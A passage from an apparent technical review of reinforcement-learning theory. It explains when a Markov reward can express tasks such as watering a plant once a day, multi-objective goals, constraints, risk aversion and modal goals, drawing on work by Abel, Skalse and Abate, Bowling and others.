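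*V*(morning only) + *V*(afternoon only) = *V*(both) + *V*(neither).

If each good policy scored higher than each bad one, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right. The two sides are equal, so no Markov reward can express the task, even in the looser version. A different discount would change the weights in the table but not the equation. The same example also applies to the other two kinds of task, because a set of acceptable policies is a simple partial order on policies, and the returns of the four possible one-day histories obey the same equation.

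The looser version does help with some tasks. Suppose the owner objects only to a robot that never waters. If the three acceptable policies had the same value, then by the equation the fourth policy would have that value too. But a reward of 1 for every watering gives the acceptable policies values of 5.26, 4.74 and 10, and gives the policy of never watering a value of 0.

The owner can still get the plant watered once a day by choosing the time for the robot. Suppose watering in the morning and passing in the afternoon earn 1 each, and the opposite choices earn −1 each. The morning-only policy is then optimal, with a value of 10. But the afternoon-only policy, which the owner likes just as much, has a value of −10, the lowest of the four. Watering twice gets 0.53 and never watering gets −0.53. This matters if training stops short of the optimum, because the reward ranks killing the plant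 above watering it only in the afternoon.

Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, require only that every approximately optimal deterministic policy be admissible, so other admissible policies may score badly. The designer starts from an existing reward and wants to change it as little as possible, while the agent still scores well under the original reward. Banihashem and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal change is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all cases in a reasonable time.

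Miura (2023) analyzes the same example geometrically in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure, and a reward and a minimum value define a flat boundary with the good policies on one side. Such a boundary exists exactly when the region spanned by the good points does not meet the region spanned by the bad ones. In the watering example, the four points are the corners of a parallelogram, with the good policies at opposite corners. The line between the good corners crosses the line between the bad ones, so no boundary can separate them.

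Two boundaries can separate the good policies from the bad ones. If passing earns 1 and watering earns 0, the good policies have values of 4.74 and 5.26, and the bad ones have values of 0 and 10. Miura uses this reward to require a value of at least 2, and its negative to require a value of at most 8. Miura also proves that enough rewards, each with a minimum value, can separate any set of good deterministic policies from any set of bad ones, provided no good policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one. But the proof covers only the policies the designer has listed. A robot that flips a coin at each visit has a value of 5 and meets both requirements, although it waters exactly once on only half of the days.

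### Consistent directions and unreachable states

In all these examples, the right choice in one state depends on the choice in another. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can make optimal choices depend on each other in this way, at least if an optimal policy must do as well as possible from every state. Each state then has its own set of optimal actions, and a policy is optimal if and only if it always chooses from these sets. A reward also can't make it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because if all three actions are optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

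Abel and colleagues also prove that no Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's position. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If the robot may start on any square and all four policies are optimal, then every move is optimal on every square, and so moving at random is also optimal.

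The example is weaker if the robot always starts on the same square in the middle of the grid and never slips. Alice could then reward any first move, upward moves on the squares directly above the start, rightward moves on the squares directly to its right, and likewise for the other two directions. The robot would travel in a straight line, as she wants. The task would still be formally inexpressible, but only because the acceptable policies would tie with policies that differ from them on squares the robot never visits. The plain-language account by Abel and colleagues has a task without this weakness, going all the way round a grid in either direction. Both routes pass through the same squares, so any reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to shuttle back and forth between two squares.

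Abel and colleagues also give a counterexample that consists entirely of such a tie. Two policies differ only in a state neither ever reaches, and Alice accepts just one of them. Their occupancy measures are identical, so every reward gives them the same value. For instance, two robots might stay in the hall forever, though only one would water the plant if it were there. An owner can sensibly care about this difference, since somebody might carry the robot to the plant. If that could happen, the model should give it some probability, and the two policies would then have different occupancy measures that a reward could separate.

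### How the algorithm works

To find out whether a reward exists for a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues use a linear program. This is a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and computers can solve it quickly. The steps are:

1. List the *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
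3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and each fringe policy to fall short of it by at least a margin ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.
5. If the largest ε is positive, return those rewards. Otherwise, report that no reward expresses the task.

The rewards also need limits, such as −1 and 1, which the published pseudocode omits. Without them, doubling every reward would double the margin, so the margin would have no maximum.

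Suppose the owner accepts only the policy of watering in the morning and passing in the afternoon. The fringe consists of watering at both visits and watering at neither. The morning-only policy beats watering at both visits by 4.74 times the difference between the afternoon rewards for passing and watering. It beats never watering by 5.26 times the difference between the morning rewards for watering and passing. With rewards between −1 and 1, each difference can be at most 2, so the largest possible margin over both is 2 × 4.74, or about 9.5. The program returns a reward that achieves this margin, such as the one above that gives the morning-only policy a value of 10.

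If the owner accepts afternoon watering as well, the fringe stays the same, but now both bad policies must fall short of both good ones. Requiring *V*(both) + ε ≤ *V*(morning only) and *V*(neither) + ε ≤ *V*(afternoon only), and adding the two inequalities, gives

*V*(both) + *V*(neither) + 2ε ≤ *V*(morning only) + *V*(afternoon only).

The two sums of values are equal, so ε cannot be positive. A similar combination of constraints exists whenever a linear program of this kind has no solution with positive ε. It gives the designer a short proof of impossibility that anyone can check by addition.

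The only bad policies that the program compares with the acceptable ones are those in the fringe. This is enough because any policy that is not optimal can be improved until it is, by changing one state at a time without losing value at any step. If such a path started at an acceptable policy and left the acceptable set, it would enter the fringe and lose value, since every fringe policy is worse than every acceptable one. The path therefore stays in the acceptable set, and the optimal policy at its end is acceptable. A path that starts at a bad policy must pass through the fringe to reach an acceptable optimum. The bad policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, which makes it worse than every acceptable one.

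This saves an enormous amount of work. With 20 states and four actions there are about 1.1 trillion deterministic policies, but each acceptable policy has only 60 neighbors that differ from it in one state. (The paper's appendix gives a bound on the size of the fringe that leaves out the number of states, but the conclusion survives the correction.)

Partial orders are simpler because each of Alice's comparisons becomes one constraint on the values of two policies or the returns of two histories. The program again maximizes the margin.

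### What is easy, what is hard and what Alice must know

For all three kinds of task, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. However, the input includes Alice's description of the task, which may be huge. "Water the plant on Mondays and otherwise do as you like" is a short instruction, but it allows a vast number of policies, and the algorithm needs a list of them. A complete ranking of the policies in the 20-state example would have over a trillion entries.

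The rewards must also be free to take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues show that if every reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether a partial order on policies is expressible becomes NP-hard. Their proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a choice of rewards. The goal of the puzzle is to make every statement in a set true, where each statement involves three yes-or-no variables. Each variable becomes a pair of end states, one for true and one for false, and an action leads to either with equal chance. Alice requires this action to be better than a sure 0 and worse than a sure 1, so exactly one of the pair must have a reward of 1, and that one determines whether the variable is true. A statement that at least one of three variables is true becomes an action that leads with equal chance to the three "true" end states and must be better than a sure 0. A fast way to choose the rewards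 would therefore be a fast way to solve the puzzle, and nobody knows one.

To run the algorithm, Alice must know every state, every transition probability, the discount, and which policies are acceptable. With that knowledge, she could simply give Bob an acceptable policy, so the algorithm seems more useful as a diagnostic. According to Abel, Dabney and colleagues in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, it can reveal when a state representation is insufficient for the task. In the plant example, a designer who found a maximum margin of zero would know to stop adjusting the rewards and examine the state representation.

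### How common these tasks are

The theorem in the 2021 paper is that, for each of the three kinds of task, at least one environment has a task that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho restated it informally in 2026 as a stronger claim, that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. The stronger claim is false for an environment with only one state, because Alice can give a reward of 1 to each acceptable action and 0 to the others.

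The argument about improving policies implies that an expressible set must be connected, meaning that any acceptable policy can be turned into any other by changing one state at a time without leaving the set. Suppose an environment has at least two states and at least two actions in each, and the only acceptable policies are two that differ in two states. That set is not connected, so no reward expresses it. This is true whatever the transition probabilities are, as the 2021 paper points out for its main counterexample.

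Abel and colleagues also measured how often a reward exists in small, randomly generated environments. The standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount of 0.95. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the algorithm on each.

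In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. More were expressible in the looser version, which lets acceptable policies differ in value. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew larger and as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers conclude that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived corner cases, but they warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

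The connectedness requirement explains much of this. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, and each has eight neighbors that differ from it in one state. If the only policies Alice accepts are two picked at random, they are neighbors just 10% of the time, and no reward can express a pair that aren't neighbors. But people don't pick acceptable policies at random. Someone who is happy with one route to the kitchen will usually accept small variations on it, which makes the set more connected. The experiment shows that many sets are inexpressible, but it doesn't measure how many of the tasks people want are among them.

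Another experiment tested whether Bob could learn from a reward that the algorithm had designed. It used a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall, a goal and a fire. The robot slipped sideways 35% of the time. Alice's two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the robot aimed in a safe direction and relied on slipping to make progress. Bob used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. He completed 50 training runs with the designed reward and 50 with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Each run lasted 250 episodes of ten steps.

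With the designed reward, Bob quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. With the usual reward, he learned more slowly and ended up with a policy close to, but not among, the acceptable ones. The researchers scored him by similarity to the two policies they had used to build the designed reward, which gave that reward a large advantage. Abel and colleagues acknowledge how much knowledge the designed reward contains and say that neither reward is necessarily better, because the two convey different objectives. The experiment confirms that the algorithm's output can work as a training signal, but it doesn't show that designers should prefer it to a simple reward.

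### One task in two environments

A reward may exist that expresses a task in each of two environments, even though no single reward expresses it in both. In the 2021 paper's example, the agent begins in a start state and moves at random to one of two rooms. In both environments, Alice accepts the policies that press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2. In the first environment, button 1 keeps the agent where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room, so an acceptable policy ends up in room 1 and stays there. In the second environment, the buttons do the opposite, so an acceptable policy ends up in room 2 and stays there. If the reward depends only on the room, room 1 must have the higher reward in the first environment and room 2 must have the higher reward in the second.

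This proof works only because the reward can't depend on the action. A reward of 1 for pressing the right button in each room would express the task in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions too, and one is easy to construct with a partial order on policies. Suppose a robot is sent each day to one of two plants, a fern or a cactus. Alice ranks watering whichever plant it visits as the best policy and never watering as the worst, and she ranks watering only the fern exactly as high as watering only the cactus. Let *f* and *c* be the advantages of watering over passing at the fern and the cactus. If the robot visits the fern on 90% of days, the tie requires 0.9*f* = 0.1*c*. If it visits the cactus on 90% of days, the tie requires 0.1*f* = 0.9*c*. A reward can easily meet either condition alone, but both hold only when *f* and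 *c* are zero, and then all four policies tie.

Both examples depend on defining the task by the robot's policies. A person who wanted the agent in room 1 would accept different buttons in the two environments, and a person who cared about the plants would probably change the ranking if the robot began to visit the fern more often. A goal defined by outcomes may therefore transfer better than these results suggest. Still, a designer takes a risk by fixing a reward before knowing where the agent will operate. If Alice can list the possible environments, she can combine their constraints in one linear program to find a common reward or show that none exists.

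*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by which orderings of policies each can express in each environment. One formalism counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can express every policy ordering the other can. The designer may write a new specification for each environment, so a high rank in this comparison does not guarantee that a single specification will carry over from one environment to the next.

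### Are the counterexamples really goals?

Bowling and colleagues accept the mathematics but argue that the counterexamples fall outside their account of goals (Abel and Dabney worked on both papers). Their reply to the unreachable-state example relies on their assumption that preferences between policies follow from preferences between the histories those policies produce. Under this assumption, two policies with identical distributions of histories are equally good, so Alice cannot prefer one of them. This answer is convincing, especially since she can give the state some probability if she thinks it might occur.

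The once-a-day task breaks temporal γ-indifference, and adding a clock doesn't help. The owner wants the robot to water in the afternoon if it passed in the morning, and to pass if it already watered. The axiom doesn't allow an earlier event to reverse a preference in this way.

Miura suggests that tasks like this can be seen as violating the older independence axiom instead. The two diagnoses use different notions of an outcome. A coin flip between the two good policies has the same occupancy measure as a coin flip between the two bad ones. If only occupancy measures matter, the owner must be indifferent between the coin flips, but independence requires the owner to prefer the first. If whole histories matter, the coin flips differ because the first always produces days with a single watering and the second never does. An owner who gives a utility of 1 to each such day and 0 to every other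 day satisfies all four older axioms.

So only the fifth axiom fails, which again suggests that the state is missing information rather than that the owner is confused. Many sensible rules violate this axiom in the same way. For example, a warehouse manager may not care whether the robots keep to the left or the right of the aisles, as long as they all keep to the same side everywhere.

Bowling and colleagues object on more basic grounds to defining goals by behavior. If a goal is just a set of policies, they argue, an agent that receives the goal already knows what to do and has little need for intelligence. This is a good reason to doubt that an arbitrary list of policies counts as a goal. The objection is weaker against the once-a-day task, which the owner can state as an outcome without mentioning policies. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues recommend "a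 nuanced approach" to the reward hypothesis but want the field to abandon the other two dogmas entirely.

The reply works only if the designer can change how the state is described. Bowling and colleagues note that later work resolved the two-state example by constructing a richer state, and a designer who can do this loses nothing by accepting the fifth axiom. If the states are fixed, the designer must settle for a different goal, such as watering only in the morning, and the reward will treat afternoon watering as a failure.

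## Goals involving several objectives, risk or what remains possible

A Markov reward can't express the task of watering a plant once a day if the state doesn't record whether the plant has been watered that day, but adding one bit to the state fixes this. Skalse and Abate make a broader case against reward in a paper they first called "The Reward Hypothesis is False". They study goals that balance several objectives, goals that avoid risk, and goals about what an agent could still do. For each class, they prove when a scalar Markov reward can express a goal, and they conclude that it almost never can.

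Defenders of reward can call the goal irrational because it breaks one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, or they can accept the goal and argue that the state leaves out information the goal depends on. In the second case, only the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, fails, and adding the missing information to the state fixes this. The proofs also set different requirements for a reward. For several objectives, it must rank all policies correctly, including randomised ones. For risk, it must rank all histories correctly, and for goals about what remains possible, the same reward must work in every environment.

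### Why only weighted sums survive

People usually want several things from a machine. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that reward maximisation is enough to account for intelligence. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue in reply that a single number is not enough for goals with several objectives, and Skalse and Abate support this argument mathematically.

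Suppose a robot carries enough water for one plant a day, and its owner has a fern and a cactus. Each plant gets its own reward, so every policy has two values. Skalse and Abate define a multi-objective goal as any rule that ranks policies using only their values under *k* reward functions. They prove that a single Markov reward can express such a goal in a given environment if and only if, for some weights *w*, the goal ranks policies by

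*w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*V*ₖ.

The single reward is then the same weighted sum of the separate rewards.

To see why nothing else works, suppose some reward *R* produces the owner's ranking. Two policies with the same values on every objective must tie, because the rule depends on nothing else, so they also have the same value under *R*. Now take a policy that tries every action sometimes, and shift its occupancy measure slightly in a direction that leaves all *k* values unchanged. Its value under *R* cannot change either. By a standard fact of linear algebra, a linear function that stays constant whenever *k* others do is a weighted sum of those others, up to a constant. (The published proof describes the set of achievable occupancy measures as open. It isn't, because it includes its own boundary, but the argument needs only a point in the interior.)

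The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups in 1955. If a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and considered every lottery over them, whereas Skalse and Abate allow infinitely many histories and consider only the lotteries that some policy can produce.

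Weighted sums can't represent some goals, such as wanting the worse-off of two plants to do as well as possible. If a robot waters only the fern, the values for the fern and the cactus are (1, 0), and if it waters only the cactus, they are (0, 1). An owner with this goal scores both policies at 0. If the robot flips a fair coin each morning to choose which plant to water, the values are (½, ½), so the owner scores this policy at ½ and prefers it to the other two. Under any single reward, the coin-flipping policy's value is exactly halfway between the values of the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

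A reward can express this goal only in two trivial cases. The first is when one plant always has the lower value, so the other never matters. The second, which the paper's statement of the condition omits, is when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

A goal defined on expected values does not require a policy with memory. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári explains why every policy, even one that remembers everything, has the same occupancy measure as some randomised policy without memory. The memoryless policy's probability of taking an action in a state is the expected discounted number of times the original policy takes that action there, divided by the expected discounted number of times it visits the state. Skalse and Abate explain the failure partly by memory, because the best choice may depend on how much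 each objective has already received, but this is misleading for such goals. The robot only needs to be able to choose at random, though no reward makes random choice better than the best fixed choice.

Memory does matter to an owner who judges each month by how much water the less-watered plant got. A coin-flipping robot will often favor one plant by chance, so this owner prefers a robot that alternates. The goal assigns a utility to every history and satisfies the four older axioms. Adding a running count of waterings to the state is enough to express it, so the defence that the state contains too little information succeeds here.

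The goal about averages breaks independence. The owner is indifferent between fern-only and cactus-only. Mixing each half and half with cactus-only turns the first into the coin flip, which scores ½, but leaves the second as cactus-only, which scores 0. It's hard to call this preference simply irrational, since a parent with one treat and two children might also prefer tossing a coin to choosing a child. A defender of the axiom can answer that the parent values a fair procedure, so the outcome should include the toss. This answer is reasonable, but the history must then record how the agent chose as well as what it did.

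Even a simple sum of objectives can be impossible to represent with a Markov reward and a constant discount if the objectives have different discounts. *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations* (Pitis, Bailey and Ba, 2022) shows that the best policy may then have to change over time. Suppose a robot with a single state chooses each day between a job worth 3 with a discount of 0.5 and a job worth 1 with a discount of 0.9. Valued from the start, the first job is worth 3, 1.5 and 0.75 on the first three days, and the second is worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The robot should do the first job for two days and the second job from then on. No Markov reward with a constant discount can make this plan better than sticking to one job, because the robot's state never changes. The goal is still rational, since the sum gives every history a utility, and adding a clock to the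 state fixes the problem.

A designer can still train an agent on a goal that no reward expresses. If a smooth formula combines the values, Skalse and Abate suggest adjusting the policy in whatever direction increases the formula's result. The lower of two values isn't a smooth function of them, but an average that weights each value *V* by e^(−α*V*) is smooth and approximates it. For a policy with values 1 and 0, this average is about 0.007 at α = 5, close to the true minimum of 0.

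### Strict priorities

Some owners would put one objective strictly first. For example, they might prefer any reduction in the risk of flooding the house to any benefit to the plants, and consider the plants only when choosing between equally safe policies. Skalse and Abate prove that no scalar Markov reward can express this kind of priority order if the order includes at least two rewards that each vary across policies and that rank policies in neither the same nor exactly opposite order.

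The reward would have to be a weighted sum of scores for safety and the plants. If the plants had no weight, it could not break ties between equally safe policies. Suppose instead that the plants have weight 1 and safety has weight *w*, and take two equally safe policies, one of which scores 1 higher on the plants. Now change the worse policy so that it does something safer with a tiny probability, which raises its safety score by δ. The owner must now prefer it, because safety comes first, but the reward ranks it higher only if *w*δ is greater than about 1. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, no *w* is large enough for every such case.

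The proof relies on randomised policies that differ very little in safety. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so among those that differ in safety, some pair has the smallest gap. If that gap is 0.001 and the plants' values never differ by more than 10, any weight above 10,000 puts all the deterministic policies in the right order. A heavy penalty can therefore achieve most of what the owner wants. But the designer must know the gap to choose the weight, and another environment may have a smaller gap that requires a larger weight.

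The prioritised lists of utilities that Shakerinava and colleagues use in place of single numbers can express such goals exactly. If the goal also satisfies memorylessness, the lists obey a formula like the one for ordinary reward:

*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + Γ(*t*)*u*(*h*).

Here *r*(*t*) is a list, and Γ(*t*) is a matrix that lets higher priorities affect lower ones but never the reverse. If the only exception to continuity is a single disastrous outcome, two numbers are enough. The first is minus the probability of disaster, and the second is the expected utility with disasters counted as zero. A reward of 1 today adds only 0.9 to the second number if the plan that follows has a 10% chance of disaster.

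They call such models lexicographic MDPs. If every number on the list is discounted, some deterministic policy without memory is optimal from every starting state, as in ordinary MDPs. (This theorem does not cover the two-number model of disaster, because that model does not discount the probability of disaster.) Giving up continuity therefore requires fairly little extra computation.

Adding facts to the state won't let a scalar reward represent this goal, because the goal rules out trading one objective against another. Calling the preferences irrational is also a weak objection, since they contain no cycles or reversals. A better objection is that few people really hold such a strict priority. Almost everything a watering robot does slightly changes the chance of a flood, so an owner who took the priority literally would leave the robot switched off. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that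 such goals suit only objectives that people can't trade off, which may be uncommon in practice. They mention an earlier algorithm that allows each objective some slack. The plants' needs would then have some effect on the robot's choices, but preventing floods would no longer be a strict priority.

### Constraints

In a softer arrangement, called a *constrained MDP*, the agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a threshold. Szepesvári thinks most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives, and gives the example of governments that must limit a virus while keeping the economy going.

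Skalse and Abate consider a version with one constraint, a threshold on one of two rewards. Policies that miss the threshold are ranked by how close they come to it, and policies that meet it are ranked by the other reward. A scalar Markov reward can express this ranking only if the two rewards rank policies identically, every policy meets the threshold, or no policy does. Otherwise, ties between policies depend on one reward below the threshold and the other above it, whereas a scalar Markov reward values policies by a weighted sum, which has the same pattern of ties everywhere. A scalar Markov reward also can't rank policies by how many thresholds they meet, because that count jumps between whole numbers, while value changes continuously as a policy changes.

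Bowling and colleagues use a two-step task to show which axioms constraints break. At each step the agent chooses left (L) or right (R), with these totals:

| History | Base reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the base reward while keeping the expected second reward at zero or above. Option A is an even chance of RL or RR, and option B is LL for certain. A is better because its expected second reward is 0, which meets the constraint, while B's is −1, which does not. If each option is mixed half and half with RR, both mixtures meet the constraint, and the one with B is better because its base reward is 0.5 rather than 0.25. This reversal violates independence. It happens because RR earns more of the second reward than the constraint requires, and in the mixture that surplus offsets LL's shortfall.

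They say the same task also breaks continuity, but their example mistakenly treats RR as violating the constraint. The example works if LL replaces RR. Let D be an even chance of LR or RR, which meets the constraint with a base reward of 0. Then A is better than D, and D is better than LL. Adding even a small chance of LL to A violates the constraint and makes the mixture worse than D, so no probability of LL makes the owner indifferent between the mixture and D.

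A constraint can also make the best way to act in one state depend on how likely the agent was to start in another. In Szepesvári's example, an agent on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 in base reward and −1 in second reward. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 of each. Only the first step counts, and the constraint is that the expected second reward must not be negative. If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time and stays there with probability *p*, the expected second reward is 0.2 − 0.8(1 − *p*). So *p* must be at least 0.75, and 0.75 is best because staying more often reduces the base reward. If the agent starts on the left only two thirds of the time, the best *p* is 0.5.

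Adding λ times the second reward to the base reward doesn't capture this goal for any fixed λ. In this example, moving right would earn 1 − λ and staying would earn 0, so the agent always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every policy is optimal, including always moving, which violates the constraint. Learning algorithms can get around this by changing λ during training as the agent's policy changes, but then the agent never has one fixed reward.

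Szepesvári notes that a company using a randomised policy may struggle to explain why chance decided what a customer saw on its website. But if the policy must be deterministic, even checking whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. The proof uses a map of *N* cities and a reward of 1 for each departure from the first city. A deterministic route that visits every city once and then repeats has a value of 1/(1 − γᴺ), and no other deterministic route has exactly this value. Two constraints can require this exact value, so checking whether any deterministic policy meets them also determines whether such a tour exists, which is known to be NP-hard.

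Miura separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones by setting thresholds on rewards, which act as constraints with nothing to maximise. This works if and only if no unacceptable policy has an occupancy measure that is a weighted average of those of acceptable policies. It never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies, since a separate threshold can exclude each one. A designer who gives up independence can therefore describe many more sets of behavior, although the description only sorts policies into two groups.

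Constraints on averages are more open to the charge of irrationality than strict priorities are, because they make what the agent should do in one situation depend on situations that never arose. Averaging makes sense for a city that caps the average emissions of its taxis, because the city wants clean taxis to offset dirty ones. That offsetting actually happens, and a history of the whole fleet would record it. For a single machine, the constraint is probably a substitute for a penalty that the designer doesn't know how to set. It may still be the best way to state the goal, even if it is not quite what the designer wants.

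### Risk

An agent that maximises expected return prefers a 50% chance of 11 to a certain 5, but many people would take the 5. Economists usually describe such caution with a *concave* utility function, in which each additional unit adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the amount, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

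For a single decision, the designer can use the square root of the amount earned as the reward. When earnings accumulate over several decisions, the same transition needs different rewards depending on what the agent has already earned. For example, earning 5 twice should be worth √10, or 3.16, so the first 5 adds 2.24 and the second adds only 0.93.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount is at least 0.5 and two Markov reward functions rank all infinite histories in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So we can't represent aversion to risk by choosing a second reward function whose return is the square root, the logarithm or any other increasing curved function of the original return.

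The proof uses sequences of two transitions, *b*, which has the highest reward, and *w*, which has the lowest. With a discount of at least 0.5, these sequences can produce every return from the lowest to the highest, much as sequences of binary digits can produce every number between 0 and 1. So for any other transition *t*, repeating *t* forever has the same return as some sequence of *b* and *w*. This tie must hold under both reward functions. Therefore, if the reward for *t* is 30% of the way from *w* to *b* under one function, it must also be 30% of the way under the other.

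Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs the limit on the discount, but it does need some limit. Suppose the discount is 0.1 and three transitions have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. After discounting, all later rewards add up to at most about 0.11, so the first step at which two histories' rewards differ decides which history is better. Changing 0.5 to 0.6 does not change how histories rank, but the new return is not a straight-line function of the old one. Discounts in practice are usually 0.9 or higher, so this exception matters little.

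The theorem also assumes that any transition can follow any other. If the environment is a tree, with only one path to each final state, the designer can give each path any utility by rewarding its final state. Skalse and Abate reply that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward would fail in a different one.

The defence that the state contains too little information works for concave utility. The goal assigns a utility to every history, so it satisfies the four older axioms. If the state includes the running total, the reward can be the utility of the new total minus the utility of the old one. Adding the total can greatly increase the number of states, because the total may take very many values.

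Other cautious goals don't fit this pattern. Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its designer wants to maximise the total reward's mean minus λ times its variance. The table gives the scores for λ = 3.

| Second choice | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
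| Opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Same as the first reward | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Choosing the opposite of the first reward scores 1 whatever λ is, and always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25λ, so choosing the opposite is best whenever λ is above 2. An agent that doesn't remember the first reward can't follow this policy, and no Markov reward on the original state can make the policy optimal.

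Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom and say that a richer state overcomes it. A richer state can produce the best policy, because once the state records the first reward, the designer can reward the opposite choice. But no addition to the state can reproduce the whole ranking, because the goal also breaks independence. With λ = 3, a certain total of 1 scores 1 and beats an even chance of 1 or 2, which scores 0.75. If each is mixed half and half with a certain 2, the first becomes an even chance of 1 or 2, which scores 0.75, and the second becomes a 25% chance of 1 and a 75% chance of 2, which scores about 1.19, so their order reverses.

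The charge of irrationality is convincing here. When the first reward is 1, the policy that this goal ranks best turns down a second unit of reward that it could have had without giving anything up. The same goal ranks a certain 0 above a chance of winning 1 with no possible loss. A designer who wants caution would do better to use a concave utility and keep a running total of the reward.

### What remains possible

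"You should always be able to return to the start" is a reasonable instruction for a robot exploring a building. The robot must keep a way back open, but it doesn't have to go back. Skalse and Abate call such goals *modal*, after the philosophers' term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

Suppose an owner wants a robot to inspect a cellar, but only if it can get out again. In one house the cellar door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. The owner prefers a robot that enters the cellar and stays there to one that never leaves the hall if the door opens from both sides, but has the opposite preference if it locks. Each robot produces the same history of states and actions in both houses, so any ordinary reward gives it the same return in both and cannot match both preferences. Rewarding the robot for coming back would favor the inspection only in the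 house where it can get out, but it would also require the robot to return, when the owner asks only that it be able to.

Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as one that depends on the state, the action and the environment's full set of transition probabilities. They prove that an ordinary reward can express a modal goal in any one environment, because the designer can work out the modal reward for each state and action there. But no single ordinary reward expresses the goal in every environment, unless the transition probabilities make no real difference to it. If a robot's goal is to avoid places it can't return from, for example, the designer would have to list every such place in a particular house. Skalse and Abate consider this contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, where agents should be able to pursue goals in unknown environments.

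Such instructions can also make an agent safer when its model is wrong. If a simulator underestimates how often a robot slips off a ledge, a robot trained only to avoid falling may walk along the edge, while one trained to avoid places from which it could quickly fall stays away from it.

Wanting a way out violates no axiom, so it would be implausible to call these goals irrational. They conflict with an assumption of Bowling and colleagues, who define goals as preferences over histories without reference to the environment. The defence that the state contains too little information is more plausible. If the state included a bit for "can still return", one reward could express the goal in both houses. But unlike "watered today", this bit doesn't record something that happened. The designer or the agent has to calculate it from the transition probabilities, so the defence succeeds only if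 one of them knows enough about the environment.

Another reply is that people want a way back because they may need it. If the owner might call the robot at any time, the model can include that possibility and penalise the robot for failing to come. A reward that depends only on what actually happens then makes the robot keep a way back open. This approach probably covers many modal goals, but the designer must foresee why the option might matter, and the approach leaves out anyone who values the option for its own sake.

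Skalse and Abate also outline how an agent could learn the missing facts itself. While it learns its main task, it also estimates how well it could perform a second task, such as reaching the start from wherever it is. The main reward shrinks to zero where that estimate is zero. To keep the robot away from danger, the second task would be to reach an unsafe state, with a discount of perhaps 0.7, and the agent would subtract its estimated value from the main reward. An unsafe state one step away would reduce the reward by 1, and one five steps away by about 0.24. The agent must learn about the second task without carrying it out, and some standard algorithms, including Q-learning, allow this. Skalse and Abate did not implement the method, and they say it arguably can't express the instruction never to enter a state where the agent could no longer receive feedback, because that depends on another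 agent who gives the feedback.

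## The view that memory, automata or logic can repair the model

Many goals that no Markov reward can express depend on something that happened earlier. On one view, the model is at fault, not the goal or the idea of reward, and can be repaired by adding the relevant part of the past to the state or by writing the reward in a language that can refer to the past.

### One remembered action

No Markov reward can single out the policies that water a plant exactly once a day if the state records only whether it is morning or afternoon. If the robot also remembers in the afternoon what it did in the morning, the afternoon splits into two states, "afternoon, watered" and "afternoon, not watered". The owner can then give a reward of 1 for not watering in the first state and for watering in the second, and 0 otherwise. With a discount of 0.9 from one visit to the next, watering only in the morning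 and watering only in the afternoon each have a value of 4.74, while watering twice and never watering each have a value of 0.

The same repair always works if the state is the entire history. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) points out that a state made of all past observations is Markov, since it omits nothing the agent has observed. If a goal assigns a utility to every history, the reward based on changes in utility is then also Markov.

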